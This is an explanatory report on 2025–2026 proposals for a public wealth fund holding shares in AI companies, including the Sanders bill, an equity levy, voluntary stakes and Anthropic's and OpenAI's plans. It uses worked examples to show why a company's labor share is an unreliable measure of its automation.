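# Public Ownership of AI-Driven Profits: Can a Company's Automation Be Measured?

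## What a public claim on automated companies is

A public equity claim is the public's right to shares in a company and to whatever those shares earn. A state normally holds such shares through a public wealth fund, an investment fund that it owns on behalf of its citizens. A fund owned by a national government is usually called a sovereign wealth fund. Many existing funds invest surplus revenue, often from oil. Under several proposals from 2025 and 2026, a fund would instead hold shares in companies because those companies profit from artificial intelligence, and citizens would receive money from the returns. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put one version into a bill, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published another. If such a claim depends on how far a company has replaced human work with machines, it must be possible to measure that replacement within a single company.

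### What a share gives its owner

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership. Suppose a bakery company has issued one million shares, and a public fund owns 100,000 of them, or 10%. If the directors pay out $1 million in dividends, the fund receives $100,000. If investors start to expect higher profits, the share price rises and the fund can sell its shares for more. The fund also casts 10% of the votes at shareholder meetings, where the owners elect the directors.

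Owners of common stock vote and receive dividends, according to *Stocks*, a US government question-and-answer page for investors. Owners of preferred stock usually have no vote, but they receive their dividends first and rank ahead of common shareholders in a bankruptcy. Fast-growing companies, such as technology start-ups, rarely pay dividends, and people buy their shares hoping the price will rise. A fund full of AI companies could therefore rise in value for years and still have little cash to pay out unless it sold some of its holdings.

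A tax on profits also brings the state money, but on different terms. Suppose the bakery earns $2 million and the state taxes profits at 10%. The state collects $200,000 that year whether or not the directors declare a dividend, and it collects nothing in a year without profit. A shareholder has no right to cash each year, since the directors may spend the whole profit on new ovens. But a share gives its owner a claim on all later years at once, because its price reflects the profits that buyers expect. Shares are therefore attractive when the large profits, if they ever come, are far off. They are also riskier, because if the bakery fails, the tax office loses future revenue, while the fund loses an asset that it may have paid for.

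Regulation governs a company's conduct directly. A food-safety rule binds a bakery no matter who owns it, whereas a shareholder with 10% of the bakery can only vote, and the other owners can outvote them. According to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, the Sanders bill aims both to give the government oversight of dangerous AI and to give all Americans part of the value that AI creates. These aims call for different holdings. A fund can earn income from dividends and resale without any voting rights, but it needs a lot of votes to oversee a company through ownership.

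### Value added, automation and rent in one bakery

The bakery sells $10 million of bread a year and spends $4 million on flour, electricity, packaging and other goods and services from other companies. The difference, $6 million, is its value added. The bakery pays its employees from this amount, and the rest covers interest, taxes, the wear of machinery and the owners' profit. Its labor share is employee pay, including benefits, divided by value added. If pay and benefits total $3.6 million, the labor share is 3.6/6, or 60%.

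Now the company installs packing machines and lays off some of its packers. Sales and purchases stay the same, but pay falls to $3 million, so the labor share drops to 50%. The $600,000 a year that used to go to the packers now goes first toward the cost of the machines, and the rest goes to the owners. This is automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that people did or would otherwise do. The phrase "would otherwise do" covers cases like a rival bakery that opens with packing machines and never hires a packer.

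Augmentation means that machines or software make workers more productive without taking over their tasks. If the bakery buys software that helps its delivery planners serve more shops in a day, and the planners go on planning, the software has augmented them. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gives the example of spreadsheets, which replaced the lower-skilled parts of basic accounting and made accountants more productive (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). This example also involves automation, because software took over the task of adding up columns while the accountant's job survived and grew. The same purchase can automate a task and augment the person who used to do it.

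Economic rent is profit above the return needed to attract an investment. Say the bakery's owners have $15 million tied up in the company and would have invested it for a return of 8% a year, or $1.2 million. If the profit is $2 million, the other $800,000 is rent. It might come from an exclusive contract with the only supermarket chain in the region. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *The future of tax policy* that rents appeal to people who design taxes because the investor would have gone ahead without the extra money, so the state can take some of it without discouraging investment. Their list of likely rents in an economy built on AI includes unimproved land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits. They acknowledge that rent is hard to tell from an ordinary return in practice.

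Automation and rent need not occur in the same company. If every bakery buys the same packing machines and competition pushes down the price of bread, the bakeries earn an ordinary return on the machines and shoppers keep most of the gain. The exclusive supermarket contract yields rent even without a machine. A claim on companies that automate would therefore affect a different, though overlapping, set of owners than a claim on companies that earn rents.

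### The worry behind the proposals

Statisticians also divide pay by output for whole countries. The value added by all producers sums to gross domestic product, which in theory equals gross domestic income, the total of wages, profits and other earnings from the same activity. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year.

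The other official series covers only nonfarm businesses. In that series, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

Supporters of public claims worry about where this leads if AI takes over much more work. Ownership of capital is very uneven. Barr reports that the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the top tenth hold 59%. A household that lives on wages has little income from capital to make up for a shift from wages to profits.

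Workers can still earn more when their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 130 while the labor share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' income rises from 60 to 65 and owners' income rises from 40 to 65. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses an economic model to suggest a similar course for the United States, with further automation lowering the labor share and raising the average wage. It adds that pay in some sectors may fall and that inequality must grow, because so few people own much capital. The case for a public claim therefore requires capital income to grow faster than wages and most people to own little capital, but it does not require a forecast of falling wages.

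Korinek and Lockwood report that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%. Only about a fifth of individual income tax revenue comes from business and investment income. The rest is about 39% of total revenue, which together with payroll taxes makes 75%. The 39% includes tax on retirement income, so the share that depends on current wages is somewhat smaller. When a dollar moves from pay to profit, the government loses revenue unless it taxes profit as heavily as it taxed pay, and the loss may come just when displaced workers need support.

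Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose mainly to shift taxation from labor to consumption. They treat sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI companies as a complement, a kind of insurance whose returns stay modest if AI stalls and grow if it transforms the economy. The argument for shares is stronger in the more distant future they also model, where autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing part of the economy's resources, so that human consumption becomes too small a base to tax. For that future, they propose taxing the AI systems themselves. A shareholder would also have a claim on the wealth those systems accumulate, at least on paper.

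How much the insurance pays depends on competition among AI companies. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports Barr's remarks that AI may become a cheap commodity, with the gains spread widely, or that a handful of winning companies and their investors may keep most of the gains. Public shares would earn little in the first case, when the public would already be gaining through low prices. They would earn a good deal in the second, but only if the fund holds shares in the winning companies.

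Some analysts reject the premise that shareholders are taking what workers lose. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, written for a technology-policy think tank, points out that national income includes more than wages and profits. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68%, while rental income, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, grew 92%, and taxes on production and imports grew 87%. This part of the objection is sound, so a percentage point of national income lost by labor does not necessarily go to companies.

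Long's second argument is weaker. After-tax corporate profits rose 113% over the same years, but dividends and interest payments together rose only 52%, because companies kept most of the increase for reinvestment. Undistributed profits grew 168%. Those profits still belong to the shareholders, who can expect the share price to reflect them. But a public fund that relied on dividends alone would have missed most of the growth.

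None of these aggregates shows that AI caused the fall in the labor share, which began before the current technology. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates the fall from the 1980s. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the start of the sustained decline in the early 2000s, after decades in which the share hovered around 63%. Researchers have proposed causes including technological change in general, the rise of very large "superstar" firms and higher markups of prices over costs.

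The New York economists also asked whether the latest drop, which left the share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level, differed from earlier ones. They split the change in the payroll share (pay without benefits) into two parts. One part comes from economic activity shifting between industries, for example from hospitals, which pay out much of their value added to staff, to factories, which pay out less. The other comes from changes within each industry. In 2019–2024, as in the two earlier recession periods they examined, practically all of the fall happened within industries, and they concluded that the decline followed familiar patterns. Their breakdown stops in 2024, so it shows little about AI tools that companies have adopted since.

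Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, with some qualifications. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins mostly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Barr sees little evidence so far that AI has caused job losses across the economy, but some evidence that it has made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. The aggregate figure can support a concern about who owns capital, but it cannot be used to identify a company that owes anything.

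### The five decisions

Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly twenty years, lists questions a government would have to answer before creating an AI fund, such as who picks the companies and what happens if their shares lose value. A claim that obliges companies to hand over shares requires five design decisions.

The first is which companies owe shares. A qualifying test settles this, and it might use sales, market value or some measure of automation. The purpose of the claim limits the choice. If the shares are compensation for lost work, the test has to identify the companies that replaced workers, which requires measuring automation. If the shares are meant to give everyone part of the profits from a new technology, a test based on size or profit may be enough. The two purposes are easy to confuse, and Schena cautions that government ownership of AI shares would not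 necessarily make the companies pay for the disruption they cause.

The size of the stake can be the same for every qualifying company, as with the half that Sanders would require of AI companies, or it can rise with the degree of automation. If it rises, a small error in measuring automation can be expensive, since one percentage point of a $100 billion company is worth $1 billion. The size of the stake also affects control, because a shareholder with more than half the votes can normally choose the board alone.

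A government can buy shares for the fund. The Trump administration has made about 30 investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. A government can also impose an equity levy, a tax that a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. To give the fund a fraction *s* of itself, a company with *N* shares issues *N* × *s*/(1 − *s*) new ones. The bakery, with its million shares, would issue 111,111 for a 10% stake or a million for a 50% stake. No cash leaves the bakery in either case. The existing owners bear the cost, because their share of the company falls from 100% to 90% or 50%.

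The law must also settle who appoints the fund's managers, whether they may sell its shares, and whether they may vote those shares or the fund holds only non-voting ones. Voting shares give the public a say in how companies use AI, but they also create a risk of political capture, in which the fund is used to benefit officeholders or the companies whose shares it holds, against the interest of the citizens it serves.

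The last decision is how citizens receive the money. A payout rule sets how much the fund pays out each year, and the law must name the recipient. This may be each resident, as with Alaska's oil fund, or the state budget, as with Norway's. Without such a rule, the public may own a great deal without noticing any benefit. Schena writes that income from the shares the US government holds today goes back to the government, with no specific use set in advance.

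## The proposals and how they choose companies

Most current proposals would take shares from companies that make or sell AI. A developer of AI models would owe the public a stake, and so might the operator of a large data center or a maker of AI chips. A bank that uses those products to replace its staff would generally owe nothing. The proposers' reasons for drawing the line there fit some of their aims better than others.

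### A tax payable in shares

In 2025, the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz made the fullest case for an equity levy in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They propose a one-time tax on companies that own generative AI, which produces text, images, music or code. The companies would pay the tax in their own shares.

They name four harms that the shares would help to repair. Developers trained their models on millions of copyrighted works without permission. AI is likely to displace workers, which would also reduce revenue from taxes on wages. AI also reproduces existing discrimination and concentrates wealth in a few companies. Income from the shares would compensate the people whose work and data the developers used, along with workers who lose their jobs, and would spread some of the wealth. Dividends would not correct a biased algorithm, so to address discrimination the public needs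 votes, or at least a voice in the boardroom.

One reason to collect shares instead of cash is that a tax on profits brings in little from a young technology company, which may lose money for years while it captures its market, as Amazon and Uber did. Dividends from such a company would also be slow to arrive, so Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a public fund could borrow against its shares in the meantime. Issuing new shares also dilutes owners whom the government cannot tax directly. If a Saudi state fund holds part of an American AI company, the United States cannot tax that fund's wealth directly, but new shares shrink the fund's percentage along with everyone else's. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that owners have direct access to information and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react to it.

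They do not settle which companies count as AI companies. A narrow definition, such as one that equates AI with machine learning, leaves out other kinds of AI, and a broad one can cover nearly any machine. They would let the Treasury write the definition and revise it when companies find ways around it. They point out that Congress never fully defined income either. The tax code lists examples, and the Treasury and the courts decide what else qualifies. A revenue minimum could exempt a lone programmer who adapts a free model. A chipmaker that earns more than a set share of its revenue from AI companies could count as an AI company itself.

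Officials could check a company's denial that it has AI against what it tells investors, customers and journalists. Large buyers would also have to report their purchases. The first check works well as long as companies want investors to believe in their AI. But a heavy levy would give companies a reason to describe their products more modestly, so the buyers' reports would probably matter more.

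The public could receive several types of share, and the simplest rule is that a company hands over the same mix it already has. Suppose its founders hold 100 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 900 million shares with one vote each. A 10% stake that matches this mix carries 10% of the votes. If the company could choose to hand over only one-vote shares, a 10% stake would carry about 5.5% of the votes.

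Alternatively, the company could move its AI business into a separate entity and hand over shares in that entity. The public would then own no part of the company's other businesses. But the parent company could more easily manipulate the value of those shares, because no other outside shareholders would be monitoring it, and the shares may be impossible to sell. Congress could also create a new kind of ownership interest and set its terms, such as seats on the board or a right to profits. This would suit partnerships, which have no stock.

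Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not specify a tax rate. They want enough shares to give the public a voice and to compensate people, without driving away too much private investment. They do not envision a controlling stake, so the tax has to be one-time. Even a low yearly rate would eventually add up to control. They concede that the tax would slow AI development somewhat, by making investment less attractive and by giving the public a say in what companies build. They consider this a smaller risk than the harms, but they call any conclusion about future investment speculative.

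Owners would almost certainly sue, arguing that the government is seizing their property and that the Constitution therefore requires it to pay market value. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the hardest question is whether shares are interchangeable, as money is, because a demand for one particular asset may be a seizure rather than a tax. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells, but whether publicly traded shares are interchangeable enough remains untested.

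### Half of every large AI company

Sanders took up the idea of a tax paid in shares, but at a rate that Bearer-Friend and Polcz had ruled out. He announced his proposal in early June 2026 in a newspaper article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, arguing that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate. Its opening findings describe AI as a public resource made from people's books, songs, computer code and conversations.

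Critics dispute the comparison with oil. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute. Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, but no government owns the text on which companies trained their models. This dispute is about property and has little to do with jobs. If writing a blog post gives its author, or the author's country, a claim on a company that later trained on it, the public would be owed shares even if AI never replaced a worker.

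A company would owe the tax once its AI business brings in more than $200 million a year. Under the bill, AI business includes data centers, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models and advanced robotics. The company would then issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half the company, in the same classes that other owners hold. If the founders have shares with extra votes, the public would get an equal number of those. A commission would vote the shares, and Sanders expects the fund to pay about $1,000 per person in its first years.

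Several clauses protect the fund's half of the company. Whenever the company issues more shares, it would owe the fund the same number, so giving an employee 1,000 new shares would mean giving the fund another 1,000. Limits in the company's charter would not excuse it from issuing the shares, and buying back stock would not reduce what it owes. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply 90 days after the bill becomes law, or within 90 days of a company's reaching the bill's threshold. Leddy reports that the penalty for not paying is $1 million on top of the shares owed, which looks too small to deter a company whose owners stand to lose billions.

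The amount a company owes also jumps abruptly at $200 million in AI sales. A company with $199 million owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes a 50% stake in itself. If investors value that company at $4 billion, its owners lose $2 billion over a small increase in sales. A growing company would have good reason to keep its AI sales just below $200 million.

The bill would cover far more than chatbot makers. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis, concludes that the bill probably covers more than the industry's leading firms. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected. Sanders's own estimate also implies broad coverage. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, values the fund at $7 trillion, so the companies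 subject to the levy would be worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI, which TechSpot reported was valued at $852 billion, would make up only about 6% of that.

Sanders's office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly right. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But the public's half would lose value as fast as the other half, and any payments that depended on it would shrink.

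### Stakes that companies agree to

President Trump also wants the public to own shares in AI companies, but with the companies' consent. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters on Air Force One about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public." Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Vice President JD Vance has said the president prefers shares to cash payouts.

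Trump has not published a test for which companies would qualify. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible partners. If the stakes are voluntary, one company could agree to contribute while a rival with the same profits declines.

OpenAI had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" two months earlier, in an April 2026 policy paper. Gardels quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to them. It could invest in AI companies and also in "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying AI." The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money or shares would come from, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once proposed a yearly tax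 paid in shares. OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the paper's web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

By July, the size of a possible government stake in OpenAI was under discussion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described very preliminary conversations about a 5% stake, with other AI companies to contribute similar amounts. TechSpot adds that Alaska's oil fund was the model. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. The White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, so the company had an obvious reason to please it. The shares would be worth the same whatever its motive, but a company that gives voluntarily can choose when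 to give and bargain over the terms.

The administration acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting grants into 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 a share. By the following July, the share price had risen by nearly 400%. But the Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip production, and Axios expects that a deal with the AI companies would require an act of Congress. Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but under current law even a gift probably needs authorization from Congress or a government-affiliated body that can hold it, according to Fortune (2026). In an executive order in February 2025, Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund but did not mention AI. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

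### Plans without a levy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two sets of options. The first, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), collects nine groups of ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts. The ideas for the fastest and most damaging scenarios include national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic cautions that the ideas are not necessarily its own positions. The findings in Sanders's bill nevertheless list the company among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, which overstates what it had endorsed.

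The second set is Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Fortune (2026) dates to June 10, 2026. It ties each policy to a level of national unemployment. At about 5%, the government would open publicly supported investment accounts to more people and widen what the accounts can hold. At present they can hold only index funds, which buy a whole list of companies, and not a stake in AI companies specifically. At 10%, the priority is unemployment insurance. Wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity come up only at "unprecedented" unemployment, which Anthropic does not quantify. The rate was 4.3% when the framework appeared.

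An unemployment trigger determines when the public gets shares, but not which companies they come from. Unemployment is also a rough measure of AI's effects, since an ordinary recession can push it to 10%, and workers can lose pay and security while keeping their jobs. Anthropic itself recommends also watching wages and the labor share. The larger problem is that the trigger may come too late. If a wealth fund is a kind of insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood suggest, the government should want it in place before the damage occurs. A fund that starts buying after AI has displaced much of the workforce may have to pay share prices that already reflect the profits from AI.

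The best-known comparable idea from outside the United States is the "AI Bond", which Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy proposed for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. According to Anthropic's summary, the bond would ensure enough investment in the "AI stack", the layers of technology on which AI depends, and spread the returns more evenly across Britain. Casey, Rockall and Roy worry about regions as well as households because AI research jobs are concentrated in a few cities, such as London. Since the plan starts with an investment rather than a tax, it doesn't need to define which companies qualify.

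| Proposer | Date | Qualifying test | Size of stake | Means of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | 2025 | Ownership of generative AI, as defined by the Treasury | Open, but short of control | One-time tax in shares |
| Casey, Rockall and Roy (UK) | By October 2025 | None | Open | Investment through an "AI Bond" |
| Anthropic, list of ideas | October 2025 | None for companies; meant for severe disruption | Open | Wealth fund acquires AI assets |
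| OpenAI, policy paper | April 2026 | None | Open | Fund invests; source of money undecided |
| President Trump | June 5, 2026 | The company's consent | 1–5% discussed | Voluntary transfer |
| Anthropic, framework | June 10, 2026 | None for companies; national unemployment | Open | Investment accounts first, wealth funds in the extreme case |
| Senator Sanders | June 18, 2026 | More than $200 million a year from AI business | 50% | One-time tax in new shares |
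| OpenAI, reported talks | July 2026 | A leading US AI company that consents | 5% | Donated shares |

### Support and status in December 2026

Many Americans support a large public stake in AI companies, at least when a pollster describes it in one sentence. In July 2026, news reports put support for a 50% stake at 69%. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, attributed this figure to a survey of 1,690 adults. The survey did produce that figure, but from only half of its respondents.

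The polling company Verasight ran the survey on June 18 and 19, the day Sanders introduced his bill and the day after, and named no outside sponsor. Verasight split the respondents at random, according to its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It told 849 people that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. In this group, 69% supported the proposal, 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. The other 841 people read the same sentence with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported the proposal. Verasight gives a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which works out to about 4 points for each half, so the gap could be due to chance.

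Both versions show a clear majority, but probably not a firm one. The most common answer by far was "somewhat support", and respondents could not say they were unsure. When another question in the same survey asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose "not sure". The wording also left out the $200 million line, the cost to existing shareholders and who would run the fund. JUST Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports a separate 2026 poll on the general principle.

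None of the proposals is known to have put any shares into public hands by December 2026. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, on June 18, and the official record lists no later step. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. If it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

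According to reports from July, the talks about voluntary stakes were still at an early stage. OpenAI followed up on its April paper with *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on August 17, which announced grants to 14 independent projects that test or build on the company's ideas. Anthropic's framework remains a set of recommendations to the government.

In June 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced moves toward selling shares to the public. A stock market listing makes some of the proposals easier to carry out. A government fund can buy a listed company's shares on the market, and officials can use the share price to value the fund's holdings. Defenders of a levy can argue more plausibly that the shares are as interchangeable as cash. Once a stock index includes an AI developer, the investment accounts in Anthropic's framework could own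 a small stake in it through an ordinary index fund.

In another respect, a listing makes a levy harder. While a company is private, its founders, employees and private investors bear the cost. After a listing, so does anyone who has bought the stock, possibly including pension savers through their funds. A voluntary gift would also dilute these new shareholders, and the directors would have to justify it to them.

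### What the tests measure

Suppose a bank replaces 5,000 employees, who each cost it $100,000 a year, with AI software that costs $50 million a year. The bank saves $450 million a year. The software company's sales rise by $50 million, which counts toward the $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill. If the software company crosses that threshold, it owes half its shares. The bank's savings don't count because it sells loans, not AI, so it owes no shares.

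Conversely, a developer whose large AI model helps engineers design better bridges without replacing any of them owes the same 50% as one whose model replaces call center workers. A test based on sales measures how much AI a company sells, but does not distinguish automation from augmentation. The change in work also happens at the customer's workplace.

Amazon would qualify for the levy because it rents out data centers for AI. The bill would also require structural separation, meaning Amazon would have to split its AI business from the rest of the company, and the tax would apply only to the AI business. Amazon's shops and warehouses, where robots do work that people used to do, would not be taxed unless they counted as AI businesses themselves.

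Other tests have the same limit. The bill sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is at best a rough sign of what a model can do and doesn't show who uses it or for what. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, in one of the ideas that Anthropic collected, suggest a cash tax on AI revenue to pay for help to displaced workers. The tax would apply to companies above a certain market value, but market value reflects the profits that investors expect from any source. Trump's version relies on the company's consent, which is not a measurement.

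A test of this kind is right for some purposes. If the public deserves shares because developers trained their models on its writing, then the developers, not the bank, owe those shares. The test also suits concern about a few AI companies growing too rich and powerful. Of the harms Bearer-Friend and Polcz list, lost work fits the test worst, because the developer's customer is usually the one that lays people off.

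The producer test does capture some of the gain from those layoffs, because the developer profits from them through the price of its software. How much it captures depends on competition. In the example the developer receives $50 million, a tenth of the wages that the bank no longer pays, and some of this covers its own costs. With little competition among developers, the price might rise to $400 million, and the developer's shareholders would receive most of the gain. With strong competition it might fall to $5 million, and the bank, or its customers if banks also compete, would keep almost everything. So the more AI developers compete, the less a claim on their shares reflects the jobs that their products replace.

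Only OpenAI's paper explicitly includes companies like the bank in the portfolio, since its fund could invest in businesses that adopt AI. But the fund would hold those shares as an ordinary investor. It would own the same percentage of a bank that had cut 5,000 jobs as of one that had cut none, and neither bank would owe it anything.

Under the Sanders bill, the bank would at least have to report its AI spending, because anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest a similar rule. The bank's report would show that it had spent $50 million on AI, but not whether the software replaced 5,000 employees or helped them work faster.

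## What a company's labor share can and cannot show

The bank's payroll could be more informative than its software bill. When the bakery automated its packing, its labor share fell from 60% to 50%. A tax office could therefore calculate every company's labor share once a year and treat a large fall as a sign of automation. The calculation is simple, and auditors already check most of the figures. But a company's labor share also falls for reasons unrelated to automation, and the same automation can reduce it by very different amounts.

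### One company, five outcomes

Suppose a company has annual sales of $100 million and buys inputs for $40 million, so its value added is $60 million. It pays its staff $45 million and keeps $15 million. Its labor share, pay divided by value added, is 45/60, or 75%. The table shows this company in four other situations.

| Situation | Sales | Purchases | Value added | Pay | Profit | Labor share |
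|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Human contractors replace 30 of pay for 28 | 100 | 68 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 47% |
| An AI vendor replaces 30 of pay for 28 | 100 | 68 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 47% |
| The company's own AI replaces 30 of pay at negligible cost | 100 | 40 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| No automation, higher prices | 115 | 40 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60% |

The company's accounts look the same whether it hires the contractor or the AI vendor. In both cases it stops paying 30 in wages and starts paying a bill of 28, and its books don't show whether people or machines now do the work. A levy triggered by the fall in labor share from 75% to 47% would therefore charge the company as much for moving jobs to a call center in another city as for replacing them with AI.

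A company's labor share can fall even when the outside service costs more than the pay it replaces. If a company replaces pay of *d* with a service that costs *c*, its labor share falls whenever *d*/*c* is greater than its starting labor share. Here *d* is 30 and the starting share is 75%, so the share falls at any price below 40. A company that paid 39 for work it used to get for 30 would still look as though it had automated.

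An official could try to trace the 28 to its recipient. Suppose a contractor receives it, pays 25 to its own staff and keeps 3. The two companies together then pay 40 out of a value added of 60, or 67%. If an AI developer receives the money instead, pays 4 to its staff and spends 14 on computing, the two together pay 19 out of 46, or 41%. Combining the accounts therefore shows the difference. But the developer has thousands of other customers and no reason to divide its payroll among them, and the calculation leaves out the pay of employees at the company that supplies the computing.

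The same automation can also produce different labor shares, depending on who owns the AI and how much competition the company faces. After cutting the same 30 in wages, the company has a labor share of 47% if it rents AI from a vendor and 25% if it runs its own. If rivals force the company with its own AI to cut its prices by the full 30 it saved, sales fall to 70, value added falls to 30 and the share is 50%. A stake that rose as the labor share fell would be largest for the company that kept the savings, so it would depend on profit rather than automation, though profit may be a reasonable thing to tax.

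The company in the last row of the table automates nothing, but its labor share drops by 15 points, to 60%, because it raises its prices and keeps its customers. Augmentation could also lower the share to 60%, if new software helped the same staff on the same pay bring in 15 more after the cost of any extra materials.

### How accounting choices move the figure

Suppose the company replaces the 30 in wages by buying machines that lose 28 in value each year. Accountants treat the machines as an investment and spread their cost over several years as depreciation. Gross value added is calculated before depreciation, so it stays at 60 and the labor share is 25%. Net value added subtracts depreciation, which leaves 32 and a labor share of 47%, the same as when the company rents an AI service. A tax office that used the gross figure would therefore treat companies that buy machines as far more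 automated than companies that rent AI services.

The net figure is therefore fairer, but it depends on the company's estimate of how long its machines will last. If the company assumes they will last twice as long, yearly depreciation is 14, net value added is 46 and the labor share is 33%.

Some pay also counts as investment. If the company pays 10 of the original 45 to programmers for software it will use for years, and records that 10 as an asset, only 35 appears among its expenses. A labor share calculated from those expenses is 35/60, or 58%. National statisticians would count the software as something the company produced for itself, which raises value added to 70 and gives a labor share of 45/70, or 64%. Accounting rules also differ, since American companies write off most research spending at once, while international standards treat some development work as an investment.

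Pay in shares is harder to value. Companies normally record it at the shares' value when granted. If the price triples before employees can sell, the accounts still count only the original value as pay. Many technology companies also publish "adjusted" profits that leave out the expense of share pay, and anyone who combines those profits with ordinary payroll figures will miscalculate the labor share.

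Owners who work in the company cause the opposite problem from highly paid staff. A founder may take no salary and live on dividends, so part of the profit is really pay. If hiring someone to do the founder's job would cost 6, the company's labor share is 51/60, or 85%, instead of 75%. This matters most in small companies and partnerships.

Payments within a group of companies can also distort the share. If the company pays a foreign subsidiary 10 to use its own brand name, its domestic value added falls to 50 and its labor share rises to 90%. Group accounts cancel out such payments, but they combine workers and profits from every country.

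The ratio stops working when a company loses enough money. If the company's sales fall to 80 while its costs stay the same, value added is 40 and the labor share is 45/40, or 113%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. On these figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, so its value added was negative, and its labor share would be too. Under a formula that charges companies for a low share, OpenAI would look more automated than a company with no employees, whose share is zero.

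### What research on companies finds

Economists who study automation also have to account for the effect of prices. *The Future of Labor* (Cheng, Drozd and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model in which a company's labor share, before it automates anything, is labor's fraction of production costs divided by the company's markup. The markup is the ratio of price to cost, and costs here exclude purchased inputs. If the original profit of 15 in the worked example is just the ordinary return on capital, costs are 60, and labor makes up 75% of them. When the company raises its prices, it takes in 75 for the same costs, so its markup is 1.25. Dividing 75% by 1.25 gives the 60% in the table.

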